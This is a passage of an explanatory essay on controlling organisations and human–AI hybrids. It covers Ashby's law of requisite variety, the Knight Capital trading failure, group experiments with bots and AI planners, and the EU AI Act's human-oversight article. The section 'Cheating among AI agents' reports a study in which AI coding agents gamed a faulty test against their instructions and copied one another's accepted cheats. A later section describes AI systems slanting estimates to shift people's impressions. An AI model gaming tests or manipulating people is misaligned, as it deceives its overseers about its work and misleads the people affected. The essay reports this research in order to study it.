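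Her point counts strongly against the idea that powerful organisations are bound to make people worse off. It is weaker evidence about what organisations aim at. Human welfare can rise as a by-product of selling people things, or because voters, unions and courts insist on it, and the gain lasts only as long as those conditions do. Hillis himself was fairly hopeful. He compared people in organisations to cells in a body, which he thought are generally better off than single cells, although they had to give up reproducing on their own. The physicist Frank Wilczek said that was a lot to give up.

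### Collective, speed and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom ruled out organisations in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He wrote that companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

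In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** combines many smaller intellects so that the whole vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

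Companies and countries come closest to the collective form. Bostrom treated them as examples of collective intelligence, which is best at problems that people can split into parts, work on in parallel and check separately. Building a space shuttle is such a problem, but an office full of mediocre writers would not have produced *In Search of Lost Time*. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* gives similar examples of where groups fall short of the other two forms, speed and quality. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

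Organisations can even be slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee can react as fast as anyone else, but no faster. Any intelligence the organisation adds was applied earlier, in setting up procedures and incentives, which may have taken months or years.

Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence excludes today's companies almost automatically, because it requires a system to far outperform any that exists now, as he acknowledged. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, and on that basis alone he thought present-day humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of that time. As an example that would meet the definition today, he imagined a planet with our technology and a million times as many people,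 including some 700,000 living geniuses of Newton's or Einstein's calibre. He also warned that such a civilisation need not be wise, and could solve almost any technical problem but still collapse because it got a few important things wrong.

### The abilities that make superintelligence dangerous

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set aside the question of definition and asked which dangerous abilities companies have. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, he agreed that they are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. On other tasks, a company does about as well as its best employee. A firm the size of Microsoft could have chosen its strongest Go player in 2010 and still not have beaten the world champion. In 1999, Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people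 who voted on their moves over the internet.

Yudkowsky thought corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is following, and a company's share price may drop as soon as it announces a foolish plan. Few companies use internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on future events and the prices combine what they know. A company also cannot improve the basic workings of its employees' brains, as an AI might improve its own program.

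He also doubted that companies pursue their interests single-mindedly. A company might gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, but the managers who arranged it would risk prison while most of the benefit went to others. Companies are also surrounded by competitors, governments and a critical public, all at least as intelligent and fast as they are. Yudkowsky contrasted them with a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could think much faster than people, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself and pull far ahead of its rivals. It could also pursue its goal by turning everyone into paperclips, which even the directors of a tobacco company would oppose.

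The argument about motives still seems strong, but the argument about abilities has aged because it assumes that a company's intelligence is almost entirely human. A firm that had to win at Go or chess today would run a program that no person can beat. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, says Claude far outpaced him once he had pointed it in the right direction. So even in some very difficult work, a company is no longer limited to the level of its best employee. AI models can also work faster than people and run in many copies, two of the advantages that Yudkowsky attributed only to machines. These abilities don't make the whole company superintelligent while people still choose its strategy at human speed, but hybrids are outgrowing some of the limits he described, which applied to organisations of people.

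### Words and facts

Much of the disagreement over "superintelligence" is about what the word means. Hillis, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all accept that organisations can do some things no individual can and are worse than individuals at others. Hillis applies the word to systems that exceed people in some important respects, while Bostrom reserves it for systems that exceed them in almost all. Bostrom's usage is more helpful. The video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* points out that if being better than any human at rocket design is enough, a calculator is a superintelligence in arithmetic. A word that covers calculators and supermarkets doesn't help identify a system that could outthink people at nearly everything. Whether a state is "really" an agent is also largely a question of definition, at least for anyone who wants to predict or correct what it does.

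The word "superintelligence" can still mislead people about facts. Yudkowsky warned against reasoning that superintelligent AI will be no more dangerous than companies because companies are superintelligences too. He also objected to using the comparison to call companies the real danger without first showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. Both conclusions need evidence about what companies and AI systems can do, which a shared label doesn't provide.

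The dispute about emergent goals is factual, and it matters most for steering. One test is what happens when the people with formal authority want an organisation to change. If a new chief executive can end a practice in a year, the practice probably served goals that the previous managers had chosen or tolerated. If owners, managers and staff all want it to stop and it keeps coming back in new forms, it is a real example of the emergent goals Hillis describes. His talk included no such case, and the voting paradox shows only that one is possible.

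## Can a controller steer a system more complex than itself?

Hillis argued from Ashby's law of requisite variety that no individual can control a large organisation. To control something, he said, "you have to have as many states as the thing you're controlling". But Ashby's proof of the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) compares the controller with the disturbances it has to deal with, which are usually far fewer than the states of the whole system. One person may therefore be able to steer more than Hillis thought.

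### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby set out the law as a game between two players. D chooses a disturbance, such as a cold night. R, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. R tries to keep the outcome as steady as possible. Variety is the number of distinguishable disturbances, responses or outcomes. Ashby's table has nine disturbances and three responses, and each letter stands for a different outcome:

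| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | **k** | m | **b** | **c** | **h** | **j** | a | l |
| β | f | e | **k** | b | q | h | d | p | n |
| γ | **k** | f | a | b | c | m | d | **j** | **h** |

No letter appears twice in the same row, so if R always gives the same response, the nine disturbances lead to nine different outcomes. R can reduce that number only by switching between responses. With three rows, each outcome appears at most three times in the table, so it can result from at most three disturbances. The nine disturbances must therefore lead to at least three different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

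R may not be able to reach this minimum, because a regulator needs the right responses as well as enough of them. The bold letters in Ashby's table show R's best play. R can produce outcome k for disturbances 1, 2 and 3, but disturbance 4 always leads to b, and disturbance 5 leads to c or q, which no other disturbance can produce. R ends up with five outcomes (k, b, c, h and j) instead of three.

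Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Variety can be measured in bits by using logarithms to base 2. Nine disturbances have a variety of 3.170 bits and three responses have 1.585 bits, so at least 1.585 bits remain in the outcomes, which is three outcomes again. The Cybernetics Society quotes Ashby's slogan for this as "only variety can destroy variety".

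The law is a fact about tables, so no invention can break it, but it applies to a real system only if the table's assumptions hold there. One assumption, often false, is that different disturbances give different outcomes when the response stays the same. In a house with thick walls, nine outdoor temperatures might lead to only three indoor ones with the heating unchanged. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that the slogan leaves out this kind of buffering. Ashby's fuller formula includes it. If each outcome appears k times within a row of the table, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by a further log k. With nine disturbances, three responses and k = 3, the regulator might hold a single outcome.

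The game also lets R see the disturbance and respond before the outcome begins, as a mouse may reach its hole before the cat strikes. A regulator that detects a disturbance only through the damage it causes can't do this, and Ashby accepted that its control would be imperfect. A simple count also gives equal weight to a daily nuisance and a once-in-a-century flood. Ashby gave another version that accounts for probabilities, but neither version measures how much harm each outcome does.

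### Does the law put companies beyond anyone's control?

A thermostat can only switch a boiler on or off, yet it can hold the temperature of a living room that contains more than 10²⁷ molecules of air. It can do this because almost none of the differences between one arrangement of the molecules and another affect the temperature. The main difficulty in regulating a large system is the variety of disturbances that threaten the outcomes the regulator is meant to protect. Ashby wrote that size itself does not make a large system hard to regulate.

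Hillis instead compared the controller with everything the organisation might do. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the law similarly for AI agents, requiring an agent to have at least as much variety as its environment. Taken literally, this version would rule out both thermostats and bacteria as controllers. Principia Cybernetica points out that a bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it normally finds food and avoids poison.

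The number of responses a controller needs also depends on how exact its goal is. Suppose 1,000 kinds of trouble could hit a chain of shops, and each would lead to a different annual profit if the owner always responded in the same way. An owner who insists on one exact profit needs at least 1,000 responses. If any of 250 profits would be acceptable, four responses might be enough, because each response could produce an acceptable profit for up to 250 of the troubles.

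Problems also often occur together. Twenty machines that can each work or fail have more than a million possible combinations, but if only a power cut ever stops them, one backup generator is enough. Ashby called a regularity like this a constraint. He thought that a regulator that can't get more responses or lower its standards can succeed only by finding a constraint.

Ashby still thought that the law set a severe limit on what one person could do. He reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", even though people said his control was total. Size matters indirectly, because a system with more parts usually has more that can go wrong. A chief executive may be able to keep a company solvent or withdraw it from a country, but can't personally ensure that 100,000 employees treat every customer fairly.

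So the law supports a weaker conclusion than Hillis's, which is that no individual can control everything a large organisation does. Whether someone can control a particular outcome depends on how many different things disturb it, and nobody seems to have counted these for a real company. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to institutions and nations "more art than science". Hillis himself said later in the discussion that people "aren't powerless" to influence organisations' goals.

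A better argument starts from Hillis's passing remark that organisations with emergent goals often treat their owners' influence as noise. Ashby had observed that passengers can't tell from a smooth flight whether the air outside is gusty, because a good automatic pilot cancels the gusts. If a company protected its own growth in the same way, it would treat an owner's order to shrink as another disturbance to cancel. The owner would then have to overcome whatever the company did in response, so the company's large range of possible actions would matter after all. But this argument only works for organisations that really have emergent goals.

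### Fewer disturbances or more responses

A controller with too few responses can reduce the variety that reaches it or increase its own. The British cybernetician Stafford Beer, who applied Ashby's ideas to management, called these attenuation and amplification. Managers attenuate with rules, summaries and limits, and they amplify with delegates and tools.

Beer tried both in Chile in the early 1970s, when the government asked him to help run its newly nationalised industries. In his design, called Cybersyn, factories sent in production figures by telex and a computer program looked for unusual changes. A factory had some time to fix a problem itself before the program alerted the managers above it, so the managers received far fewer messages and the factories supplied most of the responses. The 1973 coup ended the project before anyone could find out how well it would work.

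Attenuation loses information. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. Few elderly people use the app, so the company may cut routes that elderly people depend on, and the data will not show the mistake. Rules and limits have a similar drawback, as with the refund software that prevents clerks from making a kind exception.

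Ashby illustrated amplification with the example of 20 men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They may not manage it by adjusting the controls in each room themselves. But if they work as mechanics maintaining 2,000 air conditioners, the air conditioners can do the adjusting. Ashby compared this to a crane, whose operator doesn't supply the power that lifts the load. Similarly, the mechanics don't supply most of the information, because each air conditioner senses the state of its own room.

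He also calculated the gain for a hypothetical water bath that needs 100 temperature corrections a day, each a choice between warming and cooling. The corrections add up to 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If designing and building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the thermostat multiplies its maker's regulation by about 36 in the first year.

Amplification makes the mechanics depend on the machines, so it works well only if the machines rarely fail together. If each conditioner breaks down about once a year, and the breakdowns are unrelated, the 20 men share five or six repairs a day. But if a faulty part stops all 2,000 on the same morning, each man has 100 rooms to deal with.

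Human delegates can respond to problems that nobody planned for, but they have goals of their own. Chin and colleagues cite Wells Fargo, a bank that rewarded staff for the number of accounts each customer held. Staff set up numerous fake accounts to raise the figure. Stricter rules might have prevented this, but they also reduce the freedom to respond that makes delegates useful. Tools pose a different problem, because someone has to choose among them. Wang and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should normally work with a small set of options and turn to the full set only when those fail.

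### Does a good controller need a model?

A controller also has to know which response to use. According to a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. People often cite the theorem as proof that a controller needs an internal model of what it controls.

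The proof shows much less than that. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that the best regulator never gains by choosing at random between responses with different outcomes. If two responses to the same state have the same outcome, the regulator can drop one of them. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has exactly one response for each state, and Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

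The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth criticised this step in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). In the proof, the regulator already has complete information about the system's state. A useful model helps a regulator work out what it can't see, but the theorem doesn't show that a regulator needs one. Under the proof, a list of instructions would count as a model, as would a machine that gave the same response to everything, if that response happened to work. The measure of success is also odd, because a heater that always kept a room at exactly 50 degrees would get a perfect score, whatever temperature people wanted.

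Wentworth proved a stronger result for a harder problem, in which the regulator observes only part of the system and must store information before it is given one of many possible tasks. To do well at all of them, it must keep all the information it has gathered about the system's likely state. This problem is closer to the one faced by people who oversee a hybrid, since they rarely know in advance what they will have to fix. Following a checklist may work very well for the problems it covers, but it doesn't prepare them for others.

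### Four requirements for control

Chin and colleagues combine Ashby's law with ideas from management and engineering. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, which would not come about anyway, and reliably achieve them. By their account, a person or group needs four things:

1. They must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. A deadlocked parliament can't set any. A traveller who refuses to leave a blocked road may miss a flight that a detour would have saved.
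2. They need a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors, so the loop failed at the first step.
3. They need requisite variety, which includes acting quickly enough and in the right place as well as having enough power. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but that is no help if its owner has set it never to run at full power.
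4. The goals of the system's parts must fit together well enough. If one manager keeps dismissing staff to save money while another keeps hiring to raise output, both may be serving the company's goals but undoing each other's work.

This definition concerns what people can achieve, rather than which machines obey them. People can therefore lose control without anyone or anything else gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence may no longer be able to decide cases reliably, even though no AI system is trying to run the court. Control also depends on whose goals we consider. A driver who steals a delivery truck controls the truck, but the company that owns it has lost control of its deliveries.

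The framework covers thermostats, parents and governments, but this breadth makes it imprecise. Chin and colleagues let context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a minister is in control. The framework's value is easier to judge in a detailed case.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. At the time, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

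Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter, it kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't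 want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it would have to buy back.

Everyone at Knight presumably wanted to avoid ruinous losses, but the technology staff pursued the narrower goal of finding the fault and left SMARS connected to the market while they looked. They needed to switch goals and stop trading, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do so.

The control loop failed at every step. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The main tool for monitoring risk relied on staff to watch it, but it didn't show the limits they were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

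Senior staff did notice a large position building up soon after the opening, but it was in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Ashby had shown how fast a search can be when each question rules out half of the remaining possibilities. He calculated that finding a particular atom in the visible universe would take just over four minutes at one question per second. But this works only if people can separate the possibilities and test them in groups, which the mixed account made difficult.

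The staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first step in many software failures, but here it relied on a mistaken understanding of the system, because the old function was still on the servers.

Knight needed only one response to SMARS, which was to disconnect it. That would have stopped the unwanted orders, whichever shares they were for. Hillis's version of Ashby's law implies that Knight would have needed as many responses as SMARS had states. The staff could presumably have disconnected SMARS at any time, but Knight lacked a way to make this happen soon enough. In the terms used by Chin and colleagues, it was something Knight could do but not something it would do.

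Knight made about 1,500 trades per second and had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed that limit in less than a second. No one watching a screen could have enforced the limit that quickly, but a program could have, and Knight already had automatic stops for some of one trading group's strategies.

The fourth requirement, that the parts' goals fit together, is harder to apply. The staff wanted what the firm wanted. But one part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, while SMARS kept processing them as if they were incomplete. This could count as a conflict between the goals of two subsystems or equally as a sensing failure, because the record never reached SMARS. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap in this way. The four requirements are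 therefore more useful as a checklist for finding weaknesses than for identifying a single cause. The SEC's own suggestions were more specific. One was to have a second person check the installation, which would have taken little effort and could have prevented the whole event.

An automatic stop with a limit tight enough to catch every fault would sometimes take a broker out of the market for no good reason, so someone has to decide how tight the limit should be. Much like Ashby's mechanics, that person controls a machine that does the fast work. In this way, a few people can steer a system that is far too fast for them, but only against the kinds of trouble they have prepared for.

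Knight had an earlier chance to prepare. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added the test data to a checklist. According to the SEC, the firm did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send out orders by mistake.

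## What has steered mixed groups of people and machines in experiments?

Researchers can repeat a game played by a small group and change one thing at a time. Nobody could do this with Knight Capital's trading failure to find out whether a second technician or an automatic stop would have saved the firm. In several such experiments, a few machines improved the whole group's results. In others, small errors or bad habits spread through the group although nobody wanted them to.

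### Bots that sometimes act at random

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, gave online groups a colouring problem. Each of 20 players occupied a point in a network and chose green, orange or purple. The group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour. Players could see only their direct neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, and everyone earned more the sooner the group succeeded.

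Players who choose sensibly often get stuck. If a player's neighbours already show all three colours, every choice clashes with somebody. When both players in a clash face this problem, neither can remove the clash alone. Someone has to accept extra clashes for a while so that others can change their colours.

In 180 of the 230 games, three bots replaced three of the people, who weren't told. Every 1.5 seconds a bot switched to the colour that was least common among its neighbours, but some bots instead picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied where the bots sat. The study's supplementary information gives the share of games solved with each design, compared with 67% for people alone:

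| Bots' position | Never random | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Chosen at random | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Fewest neighbours | 50% | 65% | 70% |

Only one of the nine designs clearly helped. With slightly random bots in the best-connected positions, the median time to solve a game fell from 232 seconds to 103. In seven of the designs, groups solved a smaller share of games than people did alone, although with 20 games per design, these shortfalls could be due to chance. The evidence for the one success is fairly solid but not overwhelming, because the result passes a strict correction for nine comparisons only when the analysis accounts for how hard each network was to colour.

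Bots that never acted at random removed some clashes but left groups stuck for longer. Bots that acted at random 30% of the time got groups unstuck but caused too many new clashes. Bots that did so 10% of the time reduced both problems, even between people who had no link to a bot, because the best-connected people began to experiment more and those at the edges of the network less. People were less satisfied with the more random bots, so a satisfaction survey would have led a manager to choose the wrong ones.

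For another 20 games, the researchers worked out a full solution in advance and fixed the colours of three central points to match it. These groups solved 18 games, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 17 solved with the best bots. The bots needed no map of the network, which fits the narrower reading of Ashby's law, under which a controller doesn't have to match the whole system. But the bots did not steer in the full sense, because they never checked whether the group was getting closer to a solution. The researchers did that checking when they compared the bot designs, most of which failed.

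### A planner that recommends links

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) tested an AI planner with a complete control loop. In each round, it observed who was linked to whom and what everyone had just done, recommended adding or removing links, and then observed the results. Players could refuse any recommendation.

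Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds for real money. A player who cooperated paid 0.05 for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 0.10. The group earned most if everyone cooperated, but each player could earn more by taking from others and giving nothing. The planner learned by trial and error on simulated players, which the researchers had fitted to the behaviour of real groups.

Across all groups, 69.5% of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, cooperation had fallen to 42.8% in groups whose links never changed and to 57.0% in groups that received random recommendations, but had risen to 77.7% in groups with the planner.

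A fourth set of groups used a rule that separated cooperators from everyone else, and ended at 61.2% cooperation. McKee and colleagues based this rule on Shirado and Christakis (2020). *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* reported that, in an experiment with 1,024 people, bots that reshaped links raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. The ranking of such strategies may therefore depend a good deal on the details of the game.

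The planner broke the links between people who refused to cooperate and left each of them with a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators, rather than isolating them. It was lenient early in the game and protected cooperators more towards the end. McKee and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple rule that used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. The rule worked about as well as the planner with 224 new people.

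This is encouraging for anyone overseeing such a system, because a short rule is much easier to inspect than a neural network. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had similar success with a game about sharing a common resource. They turned an AI planner's policy into an explainable one that performed about as well and was more popular with players.

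### A sharing rule put to the vote

McKee and colleagues decided for the players that more cooperation was the goal. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues instead trained an AI system to find a rule that players would vote for.

Each player in a group of four received coins every round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the group. One player received ten coins a round, and the other three each received the same amount, between two and ten. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets 0.4 of a coin back from it, so each player ends up with more by leaving the others to contribute. The AI system practised on simulated players that imitated real ones. New groups then played ten rounds under its rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to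 use again.

| Rival | How it divided the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player put in | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 54.5% |
| AI trained on "rational" players | Mostly to the poorer players, if coins were unequal | 57.2% |
| Human referees | As they saw fit | 62.4% |

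The winning rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. Although the human referees had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote, they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large share of what they had.

The fourth rival shows how a planner can fail if it wrongly predicts how people will behave. Koster and colleagues trained it on simulated players that maximised only their own earnings. Its rule favoured the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win. But when real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone.

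When the richest player had five times as many coins as each of the others, the AI's rule only tied statistically with the liberal egalitarian rule, getting 47.4% of the votes. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They present their method as a way to design policies that elected people would still have to decide on.

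### How small biases grow

In those three projects, someone chose a goal and designed the machine to serve it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) examines what can happen when an AI system simply learns from people, who then learn from it.

In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled 65% of sets "sad". A new group of 50 people started out almost unbiased, answering "sad" 49.9% of the time. They then answered for each set, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the end.

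The network amplified the bias because the people's answers were unreliable. When answers are only weakly related to the faces, a program predicting them does best by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial data. A network trained on random answers, 53% of them "sad", answered "sad" every time. When the answers were accurate apart from the same three-point bias, the network's bias stayed at three points.

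The drift did not appear when people took the network's place in the chain. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them, but 11% of the time when another person did. In a separate task, people estimated how many dots moved to the right, and an accurate algorithm improved their own judgement. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

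The main experiment ran the loop only once. Nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off. People who regularly learn the right answer might correct the bias. But the result suggests an easy precaution, checking a model's average answers against the truth before people start working with it.

### Cheating among AI agents

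Bad habits can also spread between machines. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The groups contained no people, so the experiments are evidence only about the machine part of a hybrid.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Correct code failed it, so the only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

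Rejecting the cheat often failed to stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid thinks that acceptance acts as permission and that the record also supplies a method. The second explanation would explain why rejection often failed, since a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test.

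Honest warnings worked better when they came early. When a team included one cheater whose code had received no verdict, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Once the cheat was on record as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted a single persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first agents had seen the cheat, 30% were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread. Whether it spreads also depends on the model. Most of the detailed tests used one OpenAI model, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

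### Where to put a person

If AI agents copy one another, a person's position among them matters. Hemmatian and colleagues distinguish a gatekeeper, who controls what passes into and out of a group of AI agents, from a supervisor, who checks what the agents produce.

Suppose a newspaper uses AI agents to turn readers' tips into draft stories. If the main danger is a flood of worthless or near-identical tips, an editor should act as a gatekeeper and decide which ones the agents get. An editor who only checked the drafts would spend the day rejecting bad ones. If the tips are good but the agents sometimes invent a quotation, the editor should supervise by checking the drafts, because screening the tips would not reveal the mistake. A gatekeeper slows the flow of tips and may keep out unusual but valuable ones, while a supervisor can check only a limited number of drafts.

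Hemmatian and colleagues call this contrast a conjecture, and it still needs an experiment that puts the same person in each position. Vaid's results suggest that the jobs of supervisor and gatekeeper may need to be combined. The AI reviewer was an excellent supervisor, but the cheats it rejected stayed where other agents could read them. A gatekeeper for the shared record could have removed them. Correcting the faulty test would have been better still, because it would have removed the reason to cheat.

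### From games to organisations

The games were easier to steer than organisations are because the researchers fixed the goal and could measure success immediately. In the colouring game, everyone also earned more from the same result. In a commentary on that study, the economist Simon Gächter suggested testing where to place the bots, and how random to make them, when people's own incentives conflict with the group's. In an organisation, a sales team and a safety team may each do well by making the other's job harder, a problem that a few random moves won't fix.

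The games are also short. Under McKee and colleagues' planner, players who refused to cooperate earned at least as much on average as those who cooperated. This did not undermine cooperation over 15 rounds, but people who work together for years might notice who does better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short experiments and long-term behaviour among the field's open questions. Group size is another gap. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the planner approach to complex networks, but only in simulation.

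The method of testing changes by experiment probably carries over best to other settings. In the colouring game, a plausible guess about where to put the bots or how random to make them would usually have been wrong. A company can't rerun itself 230 times, but it can try a change in some branches and not in others, and online platforms routinely run similar tests. There is no particular reason to expect the specific numbers, such as 10% randomness, to apply outside the game.

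### Steering and manipulation

A planner that can raise cooperation by rearranging links could be trained in the same way to isolate a union organiser or keep customers away from critics. Hemmatian and colleagues point out that an AI system that controls who meets whom imposes its goal on the entire network, so a badly chosen goal does damage everywhere. Han and colleagues add that models of mixed groups usually treat the machines as independent, but real ones may act together for the company or interest group that owns them.

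People can also deliberately produce the kind of drift that Glickman and Sharot found. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022) describes experiments in which an AI system gave slanted estimates of other people's emotions, which shifted viewers' impressions of those people in the chosen direction. The viewers were unaware of this, and people are unlikely to resist an influence they don't notice.

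Telling people which participants are machines is an obvious safeguard, and Hemmatian and colleagues consider it a precondition for trust. The evidence is mixed on whether it makes bots less effective. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which bots were better than people at getting a partner to cooperate, until the partner learned that they were bots. But the link-changing bots in Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment worked even when players knew what they were. In the colouring game, groups that knew about the bots took 153 seconds, compared with 103 for groups that didn't, but with only 20 games in each condition, this difference could be chance. Where disclosure does weaken a helpful bot, its operator has a reason to hide that it is a bot, as does the operator of a harmful one.

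Consent is harder to arrange than disclosure. McKee and colleagues let players reject any recommended link, and they argue that communities should be able to steer such systems, resist them or withdraw from them. The right to refuse individual recommendations gives people less control than that, because someone judging one link at a time can't easily tell what network the recommendations will produce or whom it will benefit.

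## Does a human in the loop keep a hybrid under control?

Many laws rely on a right of refusal much like the one McKee and colleagues gave their players. They call for a human in the loop, a person who must approve a machine's decisions or can override them. Legislators generally assume that this person will notice when the machine is wrong and intervene. The European Union's AI Act details what the person should be able to do, and researchers have gathered much evidence on how people perform in the role.

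### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Others are part of products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act separates the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, such as the employer or hospital that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs:

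1. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. The oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
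4. The provider must enable the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things. They should be able to understand the system's limits and spot faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.
5. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

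The fourth paragraph of Article 14 covers a full control loop and a likely weakness of the person in it, but it only concerns what people must be able to do. The article doesn't set a share of errors that they must catch or a minimum time for each decision, and it doesn't generally require anyone to approve decisions one by one. Knight Capital's staff presumably had the equivalent of a stop button but didn't use it in time.

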